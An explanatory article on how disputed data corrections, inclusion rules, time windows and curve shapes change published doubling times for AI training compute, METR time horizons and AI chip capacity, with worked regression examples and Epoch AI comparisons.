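# How sensitive reported AI compute and capability growth rates are to disputed data corrections

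## How growth rates are calculated and where corrections enter

The pace of artificial intelligence (AI) is usually described by growth rates, typically given as the time a quantity takes to double. The quantity may be the training compute of the largest models (the number of arithmetic operations used to train one), the world's stock of AI chips, or the length of task that a model can finish without help. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public databases of models, chips and test results, publishes many of these figures. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests what AI models can do on their own, publishes others. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that a given model has a 50% chance of completing.

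The points on METR's chart are statistical estimates, and Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that other people can therefore criticise and improve them. Most AI growth figures are also estimates, and critics regularly propose corrections, meaning changes to the data or the method that alter an estimate. Simple arithmetic explains much of why some very large corrections leave the growth rate unchanged while some small ones change it considerably.

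### Fitting the line

The standard method starts with a list of models. Each has a release date t and a value x, such as its training compute or its time horizon. The analyst takes the natural logarithm, y = ln x, plots y against t, and draws the straight line that makes the sum of squared vertical distances to the points as small as possible (ordinary least squares). A quantity that doubles at regular intervals traces an ever steeper curve on ordinary axes, but a straight line on a logarithmic one. The slope of the line is

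b = Σ(t_j − mean t) × y_j / Σ(t_j − mean t)²

With dates in days, two conversions follow:

doubling time D = ln 2 / b

yearly multiple = 2^(365/D)

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, apply this recipe to a database of 298 series, from patents to chip production. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the METR paper that introduced time horizons, use it too. Their doubling time of 207 days converts to 2^(365/207), or about 3.4 times a year. (As a percentage that is growth of 240%, since the percentage leaves out the original amount.)

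The doubling time D is inversely proportional to the slope, so an error range that is symmetric around the slope becomes lopsided around the doubling time. O'Neill and colleagues estimate that private investment in AI robotics doubles every 9.5 months, with a 95% interval from 6.1 to 21.9. That interval extends 3.4 months below the estimate and 12.4 months above it, although the corresponding interval for the slope is symmetric.

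A few measures need different treatment. For example, the Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Analysts fit a trend directly to those scores and report growth in points per year.

### Corrections that cancel and corrections that do not

Suppose someone shows that every value in a series is too high by a factor of five. Since ln(x/5) = ln x − ln 5, the correction lowers every point on the plot by the same distance. The line drops and its slope stays the same. Kwa and colleagues provide a near-perfect case. When they required an 80% chance of success instead of 50%, time horizons became four to six times shorter, yet the doubling time went from 207 days to 204. (For an index in points, the harmless correction is one that adds the same number of points to every model.)

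A correction factor that drifts with release date, however, changes the growth rate. If the factor grows by 10% a year, it adds ln 1.1 to the yearly slope, so the trend steepens even though the models' ranking stays the same.

Kwa and colleagues ran into an error of this sort when they repeated their method on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug fixes from open-source software whose time labels are annotators' guesses. METR paid programmers to do four of the tasks labeled "under 15 minutes". They took 33 minutes on average, compared with the roughly four minutes implied by the label. On two tasks labeled "1 to 4 hours", the measured times were close to the guesses. So the labels understate the time for easy tasks roughly eightfold and for hard tasks hardly at all. The tasks that weak models pass are mostly easy, so their horizons are far too short, while those of strong models are roughly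 right. The resulting doubling time was about 70 days, against 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Six tasks are weak evidence for the exact size of the error, but the results for individual models fit the explanation. Claude 3 Opus, the weakest of the six models compared, had a horizon 7.8 times longer on METR's tasks than on SWE-bench Verified. For o1, the strongest, the ratio was 0.8.

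It can be hard to tell whether a correction changes the level or the growth rate. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) test how well models design machine-learning experiments. When they hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the newer model, Opus 5.0, fell to 49% of its normal result (95% range 19 to 104%), and the older Opus 4.5 fell to 40% (13 to 110%). They reasonably conclude that there is no evidence of a different doubling time, but with ranges this wide there is little evidence of an equal one either. They also list possible biases in the level separately from possible biases in the rate, a good practice that few other papers follow.

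### Changing a single model

Many disputes concern one model: a compute estimate that a company never confirmed, or a test result that depended on a bug. If the correction changes y_i for model i and nothing else, the slope changes by

(t_i − mean t) × change in y_i / Σ(t_j − mean t)²

A correction's effect on the estimated growth rate depends on the size of the correction, how far the model's date is from the average date, and how widely the dates are spread.

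If five models appear one year apart and y, measured in doublings (logarithms to base 2), rises by exactly 2 a year, the slope is 2 and the doubling time is 12/2 = 6.0 months. The dates lie −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 years from their mean, and the squares of those distances add up to 10. Raising the last model's value by 0.6 doublings, a factor of about 1.5, increases the slope by 2 × 0.6 / 10 = 0.12 and shortens the doubling time to 12/2.12, or about 5.7 months.

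The same correction changes the slope more when the line is fitted to only the last three models. The last model is then one year from the mean date, the squared distances from the mean add up to 2, and the slope rises by 1 × 0.6 / 2 = 0.30.

| Correction | Models in the fit | Doublings a year | Doubling time (months) | Yearly multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | five | 2.00 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Last model × 1.5 | five | 2.12 | 5.7 | 4.3 |
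| First model × 1.5 | five | 1.88 | 6.4 | 3.7 |
| Middle model × 1.5 | five | 2.00 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| All models × 1.5 | five | 2.00 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Last model × 1.5 | last three | 2.30 | 5.2 | 4.9 |

The middle model has no effect on the slope because its date is the mean date. Correcting it only lifts the whole line a little.

For n evenly spaced models, raising the newest model's value by some amount raises the slope, per interval between models, by 6/(n(n + 1)) of that amount. That fraction is a half for three models, a fifth for five and about a twentieth for ten. This makes it harder to tell whether progress has sped up lately, because that requires a short window ending with the newest models, which often have the least certain measurements.

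### Five kinds of correction

Nearly every disputed correction changes the set of systems included, the method used to measure each value, the unit, the time window, or the assumed shape of the trend.

Most published rates describe frontier models, those at or near the top when they were released, but each study decides for itself which models qualify. Jaffe and Sherburn leave GLM 5.3, Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.5 out of their fits as non-frontier. O'Neill and colleagues base a projection of AI capabilities on the 10 of METR's 32 models that have "gpt" in their names. They also compare growth across many series, but include only those with a positive doubling time and a reasonably close fit to a straight line, which 158 of the 298 had. Because this screen removed the series that did not grow exponentially, the remaining ones are not evidence that everything about AI does.

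Measurement is the work of producing each individual value. Time horizons depend on how long humans take to complete tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian report that for 29% of METR's 228 tasks, an expert supplied the human time because valid timings were missing. Scoring rules also affect time horizons. When Kwa and colleagues gave partial credit instead of scoring tasks as pass or fail, the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose to nearly two hours. They think this version probably overstates the slope, because the long tasks, where recent models gain most, more often allow partial credit.

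Changing the unit from minutes to hours doesn't affect the doubling time, because it multiplies every value by the same number. Squaring every value, however, halves the doubling time. TasteVal shows how much growth rates can differ between two reasonable measures. Its compute multiplier compares the computing time that a human expert and a model need to reach the same score. By that measure, the best models have doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 (95% interval 1.7 to 5.0). Its performance multiplier compares only the final scores, and has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023 (95% interval 8.4 to 29.8), with no significant speed-up. The intervals don't overlap, although both figures come from the same runs of the same models. Neither figure is a mistake. The compute multiplier suits someone who wants to know how much computing AI researchers could save, but not someone who cares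 about the quality of the finished work.

The time window can affect results more than any other choice in the analysis. *Exploring the Garden of Forking Paths in Empirical Software Engineering Research* (2025), which is about software projects rather than AI trends, varied the length of the study period along with many other choices. Period length mattered most, leading to a different outcome in 86.3% of the combinations, and results were especially unstable for periods under a year. Kwa and colleagues had only seven frontier models for 2024 and 2025, so they report low confidence in the trend for those two years alone. Long windows have a drawback too, because they allow more time for unrelated changes to affect the results.

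Analysts also have to choose the shape of the curve they fit. A straight line on a logarithmic plot assumes one constant growth rate. Alternatives are a line with a breakpoint, where the slope changes at some date, and an S-shaped curve that levels off. Kwa and colleagues kept the straight line because it fitted very well and because, with 12 frontier models, a more flexible curve would probably have fitted noise. They also pointed out that the early part of an S-curve looks like exponential growth. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an S-curve to METR's data and predicts a plateau in the near future. Its curve lies closer to the points than METR's line does, but it has more parameters, and the comparison is not rigorous by the paper's own account. METR kept adding models until May 2026, and the plateau had not appeared by then. Nguyen and Fithian describe the finished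 chart as showing an exponential increase.

### Checking how much a choice matters

The quickest check is to leave out one model, refit, and repeat for each model in turn. In the worked example with the last of five models raised, dropping that model brings the doubling time back to 6.0 months, dropping the oldest gives 5.5, and dropping any other gives a value in between. When Jaffe and Sherburn drop their two newest models together, the typical doubling time since the break rises from 2.7 months to 3.0, and the break appears in 82% of their resampled data sets, compared with at least 91% under every other change they tried. So the evidence for a speed-up depends partly, but far from entirely, on the newest models.

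A sensitivity analysis usually changes one choice at a time. Jaffe and Sherburn refit their trend 1,000 times for each altered choice, and the median doubling time is always between 2.5 and 3.0 months. Kwa and colleagues similarly run 10,000 random variations for each kind of change, such as resampling the tasks, resampling the models, or changing the weighting of similar tasks.

Testing changes one at a time can miss their combined effect. In the five-model example, raising the last model gives 5.7 months, and shortening the window to three models instead gives 6.0. Making both changes gives 5.2, which is outside the range an analyst would report after trying each separately.

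The remedy is to run all the reasonable combinations of choices. *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) calls this a multiverse analysis. It reanalyzes a psychology paper that reported that fertility affects religiosity differently in single women and in women with partners. Five steps in preparing the data had more than one defensible option, including which days of the cycle count as fertile and whether a woman who is "dating" is single. That made 120 consistent combinations for the first of the paper's two studies. Only seven of them, including the published one, gave a statistically significant effect. In the second study, 42% of 210 combinations were significant, and the outcome depended heavily on how the analyst classified the women who were dating. The second result is more useful because it shows that future studies should ask about relationships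 more clearly.

For an AI trend, three options for each of the five kinds of correction make 243 fits, which a laptop finishes in seconds. Deciding which options are reasonable is harder. Steegen et al. admit that this is a matter of judgement, and add that where one option is clearly right, variation across the others is uninformative. The share of combinations that give a particular result is not a probability, because an analyst can raise or lower it by adding more options of one sort. Where there are too many combinations to run, *Multicurious* (Short et al., 2026) allows for running a sample of them.

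In *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, Leamer (1983) complained that economists fit perhaps thousands of models and publish the one they like. He wanted them to report how their conclusions depend on their assumptions, and to distrust any conclusion that minor changes could reverse. In his example, a simple regression on murder rates in 44 American states in 1950 implied that each execution prevents 13 murders. Leamer then imagined five researchers who disagreed about which variables belong in the equation. Across their models, the estimate ranged from 29 murders prevented to 12 caused, but for one of the five it stayed between 10 and 16 prevented. A result can be fragile under one set of assumptions and solid under a narrower one, so researchers may still disagree about which set is right.

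*The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*, a later review, concludes that sensitivity analysis helped economics but did not transform it, and credits most of the field's progress to better research design. For AI trends, the nearest equivalent of better research design is probably better measurement, such as timing more humans on the long tasks or running old models on new tests.

Where better measurements are not available, analysts can simulate the error by multiplying the uncertain values by random factors, refitting, and looking at the spread of slopes. In the five-model example, independent errors with a typical size of 0.6 doublings per model give the slope a typical error of 0.6/√10, or 0.19, which puts the doubling time between about 5.5 and 6.6 months. With only the last three models, the range is about 5.0 to 7.6 months. The weakness of this method is the assumption that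 errors are independent. Kwa and colleagues vary the human time of every task by its own random factor, so the errors partly cancel. A simulation shows the effect of a shared bias only if the analyst includes that bias. The faulty labels in SWE-bench Verified had such a bias and did not cancel, because they were all wrong in the same direction on easy tasks.

### What a confidence interval covers

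Published growth rates usually come with a 95% confidence interval, which describes how much the estimate would vary across random samples if the method stayed the same. Readers tend to take it as the range in which the truth probably lies, but it leaves out uncertainty about the method.

The studies calculate their confidence intervals differently. O'Neill and colleagues take theirs directly from the regression, so it reflects how far the points scatter around the line. They estimate that the training compute of frontier models doubles every 5.3 months, with an interval of 5.1 to 5.5. This narrow interval treats the list of 47 models and the compute recorded for each as given. Kwa and colleagues use a bootstrap, drawing new random samples from their own task families, tasks and runs and recomputing the trend 10,000 times. This captures the uncertainty from which tasks happened to be chosen.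 Because hard tasks lower all the models' horizons together, Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of the trend more than any single model's horizon.

Leamer split uncertainty into a part that comes from sampling and a part that comes from using a wrong model, and showed that only the sampling part shrinks as data accumulate. He pictured a room full of volunteers measuring the width of a coin with rulers. Adding three more rooms of volunteers would halve the standard error but hardly improve accuracy, because the rulers are too coarse and greater accuracy would require a micrometer. The size of the model error cannot be estimated from the data, so somebody has to judge it on other grounds.

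Analysts can include the uncertainty from a choice in their interval by making that choice again for each resampled data set. Jaffe and Sherburn do this with the date of their breakpoint. When they fix the date at 11 December 2025, the interval for the doubling time since then is 2.3 to 4.8 months. When they choose the date separately for each resampled data set, the interval widens to 1.7 to 5.0 months. Most published intervals don't account for any such choices, and this one accounts for only one of many.

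A correction can matter even if the corrected figure falls inside the old interval. When METR replaced its task suite, older models' horizons fell, newer models' horizons rose, and the trend since 2023 steepened, though the new doubling time stayed within the old interval. METR warned against being too reassured by that. The interval describes what an entirely new set of tasks might have given, but the two suites share most of their tasks. Much of the error from the choice of tasks is therefore common to both estimates and cancels in the difference between them, so a shift well inside the interval can still be a real effect of the correction. To tell whether it is, an analyst has to compare the two versions on the same models and tasks.

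## Public records: estimates of training compute growth

Developers often don't report how much computing a training run took, so the longest-running growth series in AI, training compute, is based largely on outsiders' estimates. Published doubling times for the years since 2012 include one of 3.4 months and one of more than two years. Most of the difference comes from which models the analysts counted and over which years, and a surprising amount of the rest comes from one pair of game-playing systems.

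### Estimating undisclosed compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its model database, describes two main methods. The preferred one is to count the operations. For a language model that uses all its parameters on every token (a word or piece of a word), the usual shortcut is

training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens × passes through the data

When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, or two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, which adds four per parameter.

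The original 2017 Transformer had 213 million parameters and trained on 300,000 batches of 25,000 tokens. The shortcut puts its training compute at 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while Epoch's layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸. Most of the gap comes from about 62 million parameters in lookup tables, which take up memory but need almost no arithmetic.

When the design of a model is secret, analysts can start from the hardware:

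training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that a real training run achieves, typically 30 to 50% for large runs. For OpenAI's ImageGPT, Epoch multiplies 2,500 chip-days by 125 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilization of 30% to get 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a 2018 analysis with later additions, applied both methods where it could. The results were 7% apart for AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that popularized deep learning, and about 40% apart for Neural Architecture Search. Errors of that size are small compared with the growth in training compute, which has been more than a millionfold.

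For the most secretive developers, Epoch sometimes infers compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve of score against compute for models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate the new model's compute from its scores. This can bias the growth rate because newer models usually need less compute for a given score. Comparing them with older models therefore overestimates their compute, and the error grows with each generation. To limit this error, Epoch compared leading 2024 models only with models of similar efficiency.

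Epoch grades its estimates as Confident, Likely or Speculative, meaning that the true value should lie within a factor of 3, 10 or 31 of the estimate, respectively, with 90% probability. The grade reflects whichever of the compute, parameter and dataset size entries is least certain. GPT-4's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP is graded Speculative because it depends on secondhand reports about chips and training time. A factor of 31 either way gives a range of 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

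### From 3.4 months to about six

OpenAI reported in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system released in October 2017. It gave a doubling time of 3.4 months, which means growth of about 11.5 times a year. (The original text gave 3.5 months, according to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*.) The two endpoints alone give nearly the same doubling time, since 300,000-fold growth is about 18 doublings in 61 months.

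Growth soon fell below OpenAI's rate. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) noted that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times AlexNet's compute, only twice the multiple that AlphaGo Zero had reached more than two years earlier. At OpenAI's rate, compute would have grown several hundredfold in that time. They argued that this rate could not continue for long.

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, replaced OpenAI's 15 systems with a database of 123 and found a doubling time of 5.7 months for 2012 to 2022. To test why this differed from OpenAI's estimate, they kept only models from AlexNet to AlphaZero (December 2017) and found a doubling time of 3.7 months, with a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.2. So OpenAI's estimate was about right for the period it covered, and the two estimates differed because the new one included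 later years.

The models after AlphaZero also had a faster trend than the whole series, with a doubling time of 4.5 months. The line fitted to the earlier models ends at about 10²¹ FLOP, and the line fitted to the later ones starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, 20 times lower. This drop makes a single line fitted to all the models flatter than either of these lines.

Sevilla and colleagues favored a different reading, in which models split into two groups in late 2015. Training compute for ordinary models kept doubling every five to six months, while a group of very large models, mostly from big companies, started with far more compute and doubled it about every ten months. They picked the large models by eye and afterwards found a statistical threshold that reproduced the choice. Loosening the threshold enough to raise the group from 20 models to 32 changed its doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6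 months. This suggests that the group's estimated growth rate is not very sensitive to the cutoff, but it doesn't show that there were two groups. Sevilla and colleagues expressed little confidence in the distinction.

### AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero

Two of DeepMind's Go systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, seemed to have used far more compute than anything else of their time. They used most of that compute to play simulated games that generated training data. Sevilla and colleagues fitted a trend to the models that set compute records between 2016 and 2022, with and without these two systems. The doubling time was 8.5 months with them (95% interval 2.3 to 19.3) and 7.5 months without. The paper's text gives a one-year doubling time for the slower trend, but its table of results gives 8.5 months.

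Removing the two AlphaGo systems increased the number of record-setting models from seven to nine, because some later models count as records only when those systems are excluded. An outlier can therefore distort a record-based trend both through its own value and by keeping later models from counting as records. Sevilla and colleagues advise against fitting trends to records for much the same reason.

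Epoch AI's current list of notable models gives 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP for AlphaGo Zero and 3.4 × 10²⁰ for AlphaGo Master. OpenAI's 300,000-fold increase implies about 1.4 × 10²³ for AlphaGo Zero, more than 200 times the listed value. Epoch gives no reason for the lower figures, and its *Changelog* covers changes to the documentation and presentation of the database, not revisions to single models. The new values may leave out the simulated games, but that is a guess.

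The lower value for AlphaGo Zero would greatly change the early growth rates. On the listed values, AlphaGo Zero used about 1,400 times AlexNet's compute instead of 300,000 times, and the doubling time between the two rises from 3.4 months to 5.8. The doubling time for the next interval changes even more. Sevilla and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis by Alex Lyzhov, who argued that growth had stalled, on the grounds that GPT-3, the largest model of 2020, needed only 1.5 times the compute of AlphaGo Zero. That is a doubling time of more than four years. With the lower value for AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 used almost 480 times as much compute, a doubling time of 3.5 months, which means growth sped up after AlphaGo Zero.

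Two-point comparisons like these exaggerate the problem. They also depend on choosing AlphaGo Zero as an endpoint, which nobody would do given the listed values, because Google's 2016 translation system had used ten times more compute. But the comparisons show why the treatment of this pair matters so much for any claim about growth around 2018.

### The 2024 study and the slowdown around 2018

In 2024 Epoch AI repeated the analysis with 333 estimates for the years since 2010, up from 98. It also changed its definition of a frontier model. Previously, a model qualified if its compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for its time, on a logarithmic scale. Under the new definition, it must rank among the top ten models by training compute when it is released. The old threshold depended on every model in the database, so adding small models could change which large ones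 qualified.

In the same database, frontier compute grew by a factor of 5.3 a year from 2010 to May 2024 under the new definition (90% interval 4.9 to 5.7) and 3.7 under the old one (3.4 to 4.0). The intervals don't overlap, because neither includes uncertainty about the definition.

Epoch then asked whether frontier growth had changed over time. Leaving out the two AlphaGo systems, it found that a line with a breakpoint fitted much better than a straight one, and did so in all its resampled data sets. After the break, which it put at January 2018, compute grew 4.2 times a year, with a 90% interval of 3.6 to 4.9. The date is much less certain, with a range of October 2016 to August 2019. (Epoch calls this an 80% interval in the text and a 90% interval in the appendix.)

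The slower rate depends on two choices: whether to include the AlphaGo systems, and whether the trend may jump to a new level at the break as well as change slope. Epoch's appendix has all four combinations:

| Yearly growth after the break (90% interval) | Slope changes | Slope and level both change |
|---|---|---|
| Without the AlphaGo systems | 4.2 (3.6–4.9) | 4.8 (3.8–6.0) |
| With the AlphaGo systems | 3.3 (2.8–4.1) | 4.4 (3.7–5.3) |

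In its main text, Epoch compares growth rates of 4.2 and 3.3, both fitted with the same curve shape, and concludes that the two AlphaGo systems distort the trend. Epoch chose between shapes mainly with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. A curve with a jump scores better by about 6 points when the AlphaGo systems are included, but a curve with no jump leads by less than 2 points when they are excluded. If each data set gets its best-scoring shape, the rates are 4.2 and 4.4, so the outliers have little effect on the estimated growth rate. Including a jump also weakens the case that growth slowed, because the interval of 3.8 to 6.0 includes the long-run rate of 5.3.

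A straight line fitted to the whole period gives a rate of 5.3 with or without the AlphaGo systems. These systems date from 2017, close to the middle of the period, so they barely affect the slope. They make a practical difference only if an analyst splits the series near that date.

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University had found a slowdown in Epoch's data a year earlier. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) included every model with at least 10% of the compute of the previous record holder. A kinked line fit the data better than a straight one by 32 points on the same criterion, where Lohn treats a difference of less than 2 as insignificant and 5 to 10 as strong evidence. Epoch considers this inclusion rule more sensitive to outliers than its own, since one enormous training run raises the threshold for every later model. Both studies found that the very fast growth of the early 2010s ended, but they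 use the same database, so any errors in it would affect both.

Lohn and Epoch interpret the slowdown differently. Lohn stressed rising costs and diminishing returns, and thought it unlikely that anyone could return to the trend of the 2010s. Epoch recommended assuming, as a baseline, that compute will grow 4 to 5 times a year. These views are compatible, because compute can grow more slowly than it did in 2015 and still quadruple every year.

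Epoch checked its recommended rate of 4 times a year by projecting forward from GPT-3, which gave 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model of December 2023. Google's Gemini Ultra, the largest at the time, used an estimated 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is a weak test, because Gemini Ultra was already in the data that produced the rate. Epoch also reported that data up to GPT-3 alone would have given rates of 3.2 times a year for all notable models and 6.9 for frontier models. From the same starting point, those rates lead to about 2 × 10²⁵ and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The first is well below the estimate for Gemini Ultra, and the second is five to six times as high. A forecast made in 2020 for only three and a half years ahead would therefore have depended heavily on which models were counted.

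### Why Epoch's published rates differ

Epoch has published many growth rates for training compute, and people often quote them interchangeably. Epoch classifies a model in its database as notable if it is highly cited, sets a recognized record, is historically important or has significant use.

| Models counted | Period | Yearly growth (90% interval) | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 (3.7–4.6) | 5.9 |
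| All notable models, later data | 2010 to September 2025 | 4.7 (4.3–5.2) | 5.4 |
| Ten largest to date | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3 (4.9–5.7) | 5.0 |
| Ten largest to date, without AlphaGo pair | 2018 to May 2024 | 4.2 (3.6–4.9) | 5.8 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5 (7.4–12.2) | 3.7 |
| Ten largest language models to date | mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0 (3.1–7.3) | 5.2 |
| Five largest language models to date | since 2020 | 5 (4–6) | 5.2 |

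The figure of 4.4 times a year since 2010 in an Epoch AI headline belongs with the first two rows. It matches the rate in the 2022 paper, but the results table on the same page as the headline gives 4.7, based on 428 models. The 4.4 may be out of date.

The growth rates of 4.1 for all notable models and 5.3 for the ten largest differ only because of the inclusion rule. The drop from 5.3 to 4.2 comes from the change in time window. The rise from 4.2 to about 5 for frontier language models is harder to attribute to one cause, because the domain changes and the window also starts two years later. Language models started with much less training compute than the rest of the field and caught up around 2020, so a window that includes the catch-up gives a higher rate.

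Catching up also explains the 9.5. The gap between 9.5 and 5.0 comes from the starting date, not from the fact that the first rate covers all notable language models and the second only the largest. When Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the ten largest language models from June 2017 onwards, the rate was 10.0.

The number of models in the "largest to date" group has little effect on the estimated growth rate. When Epoch varied it from 5 to 20, growth for 2010 to May 2024 stayed between 5.15 and 5.44 times a year. The fifth-largest and twentieth-largest runs differ in size but have grown at nearly the same pace, so changing the cutoff mostly moves the trend line up or down. This is a strength of the new definition, but the check doesn't cover bigger choices, such as which definition to use. Going back to the old definition lowers the rate to 3.7 times a year, far below that range.

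Growth estimates are less reliable for very small groups of models. Epoch found that training compute grew by a factor of 10.9 a year for OpenAI's five flagship GPT models alone, with an interval of 4 to 63. For all of OpenAI's top models, the factor was 5.3.

### Chips, training time and utilization

Training compute can grow because chips get faster, because developers use more of them, or because they train for longer. Epoch AI estimated the three trends separately for the ten largest models to date since 2018. Each year, speed per chip grew by a factor of 1.41, the number of chips by 1.69 and training time by 1.53. On a logarithmic scale, the number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth, training time for a third and chip speed for the rest.

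Multiplying the three rates gives growth by a factor of 3.6 a year, while a direct fit to training compute gives 4.2. The results differ because many models lack a value for one of the three factors, so each trend comes from a different set of models. When Epoch used only models with all three values, the product grew by a factor of 4.3 a year, which is statistically indistinguishable from the direct estimate.

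Utilization should be a fourth factor, but Epoch left it out. Only 22 models had utilization estimates, and among them utilization grew by a factor of 1.1 per year, with an interval of 1.0 to 1.2. It would account for about 7% of the growth. The omission affects the breakdown of growth by factor, but not the total, which comes from a direct fit.

Utilization can also affect measured growth through the hardware-based estimates. OpenAI usually assumed 33% utilization for models that ran on graphics chips. If true utilization rises by 10% a year while the assumed value stays fixed, measured growth of 4.2 times a year would mean true growth of about 4.6 times. That is an upper limit, because many estimates come from counting operations, which doesn't require a utilization value. Epoch also reduces the error by basing missing utilization values on comparable models from the same period.

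Further checks changed the breakdown only slightly. With the five largest models instead of ten, the number of chips accounted for 48% of the growth. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raised the growth in chip speed from 1.4 to 1.6 times a year.

### The uncertain end of the trend

Epoch AI's newest figure, from the 5 November 2026 version of its *Trends in AI* dashboard, is that compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. At that rate, 10,000-fold growth takes 5.7 years, which suggests that the data mostly stop around the end of 2025. A separate Epoch AI summary, which links to data from as late as July 2026, gives a 90% interval of 4- to 6-fold a year. It lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

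Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Grok 4, the record for training compute rose about 24-fold in 2.3 years, or 3.9 times a year. That is close to the rate Epoch found for the years after 2018, so Lohn's slowdown did not deepen over this period. Few public estimates cover the time since then. If the largest runs go unreported, the "five largest" will include only runs with an estimate, and measured growth will fall even if real growth doesn't.

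Errors in compute estimates change the growth rate more when many models share them. Suppose 48 models are spread evenly over six years and the fitted growth rate is 5 times a year. If the newest model's true compute is three times the recorded figure, the corrected rate is 5.1. If all eight models from the last year are underestimated by that factor, the rate becomes 5.8, and if all eight are overestimated by it, the rate becomes 4.3. A shared error in a single year's models can therefore move the estimate across most of its published interval. Such errors are plausible when analysts rely on the same assumptions for every secretive company.

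Epoch's training compute figures also cover only a model's final training run, not the experiments that precede it, so they understate growth in total compute when experiments take a growing share. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes the decrease to OpenAI's shift toward post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training on text. Total compute for developing GPT-5 was probably higher, as OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* cites media reports indicating that most of OpenAI's computing in 2024 went to experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes companies testing many training recipes before they commit to a long and costly run.

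Until 2023, most progress came from more pre-training, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord notes that pre-training has scaled up little since GPT-4, apart from a further tenfold increase for GPT-4.5. Much of the new post-training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Reinforcement learning has grown fast, but from a very low base, and Ord expects further increases of the same size to become impractical soon.

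This growth may not show up fully in the training compute series. Epoch's database has a separate column for fine-tuning, defined as training that developers call fine-tuning or that clearly starts from an already trained model. Reinforcement learning could be recorded in either column. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025, the recorded total is 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, against 3.4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3 a month earlier. If the difference is the extra training, leaving it out would have lowered the value by only 15%. For a model that uses as much compute for the extra training as for the initial training, leaving it out would halve the value. Because the extra training's share of compute has been rising, the omission would understate recent growth.

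The AlphaGo dispute involved a similar question. Epoch excluded the AlphaGo systems from its main fit partly because they used most of their compute to generate their own training data, which was unusual at the time. Language models now do the same in reinforcement learning, by producing many attempts at each task. An analyst who excludes AlphaGo Zero for this reason needs to apply the same rule to the models of 2025 and 2026.

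Real growth could also slow. Epoch AI estimates that training time for the five largest language models to date has grown by a factor of 1.4 a year since 2020. Training for more than about nine months makes little economic sense, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms. On current trends, the largest runs would reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. If training time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, compute growth would fall from 5 times a year to about 3.6. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

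## Sales and price data: what changes when the unit changes

Chip sales are easier to track than training runs because sellers publish their revenue every quarter. Even so, published growth rates for AI computing capacity in recent years range from about 2.3x to 4.6x per year. Most of the spread comes from differences in what analysts counted and which unit they used.

The growth rate of the largest AI supercomputers depends on the unit. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that their computing performance grew 2.5 times a year, doubling every nine months, while their power needs grew 2.0 times a year, their hardware cost 1.9 times and their number of chips 1.6 times. Epoch AI reports that the power capacity of OpenAI's computing fleet rose from about 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, roughly tripling each year. The fleet's estimated computing power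 quadrupled each year, because newer chips do more computation per watt.

### From 2.3 to 3.3 times a year

Epoch AI estimates that the installed computing power of Nvidia's data-center chips grew by a factor of 2.3 a year from 2019 to the end of 2024 (90% interval 2.2 to 2.5). Its later estimate, which also covers chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, is a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022 (2.7 to 4.1). The inclusion of other makers explains little of the difference.

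The older estimate divides Nvidia's data-center revenue among chip models using a database of computing clusters that covers only about a fifth of the spending. It assumes that chip prices fall by 30% a year and chips last five years on average. Epoch tried price declines of 10 to 40%, lifespans of three and nine years, and different delays between sale and first use. The growth rate stayed between 2.3 and 2.4, while the estimated total ranged from 3 × 10²¹ to 5 × 10²¹ operations per second. Adding up the data by year instead of by quarter changed the growth rate more, lowering it to 2.1.

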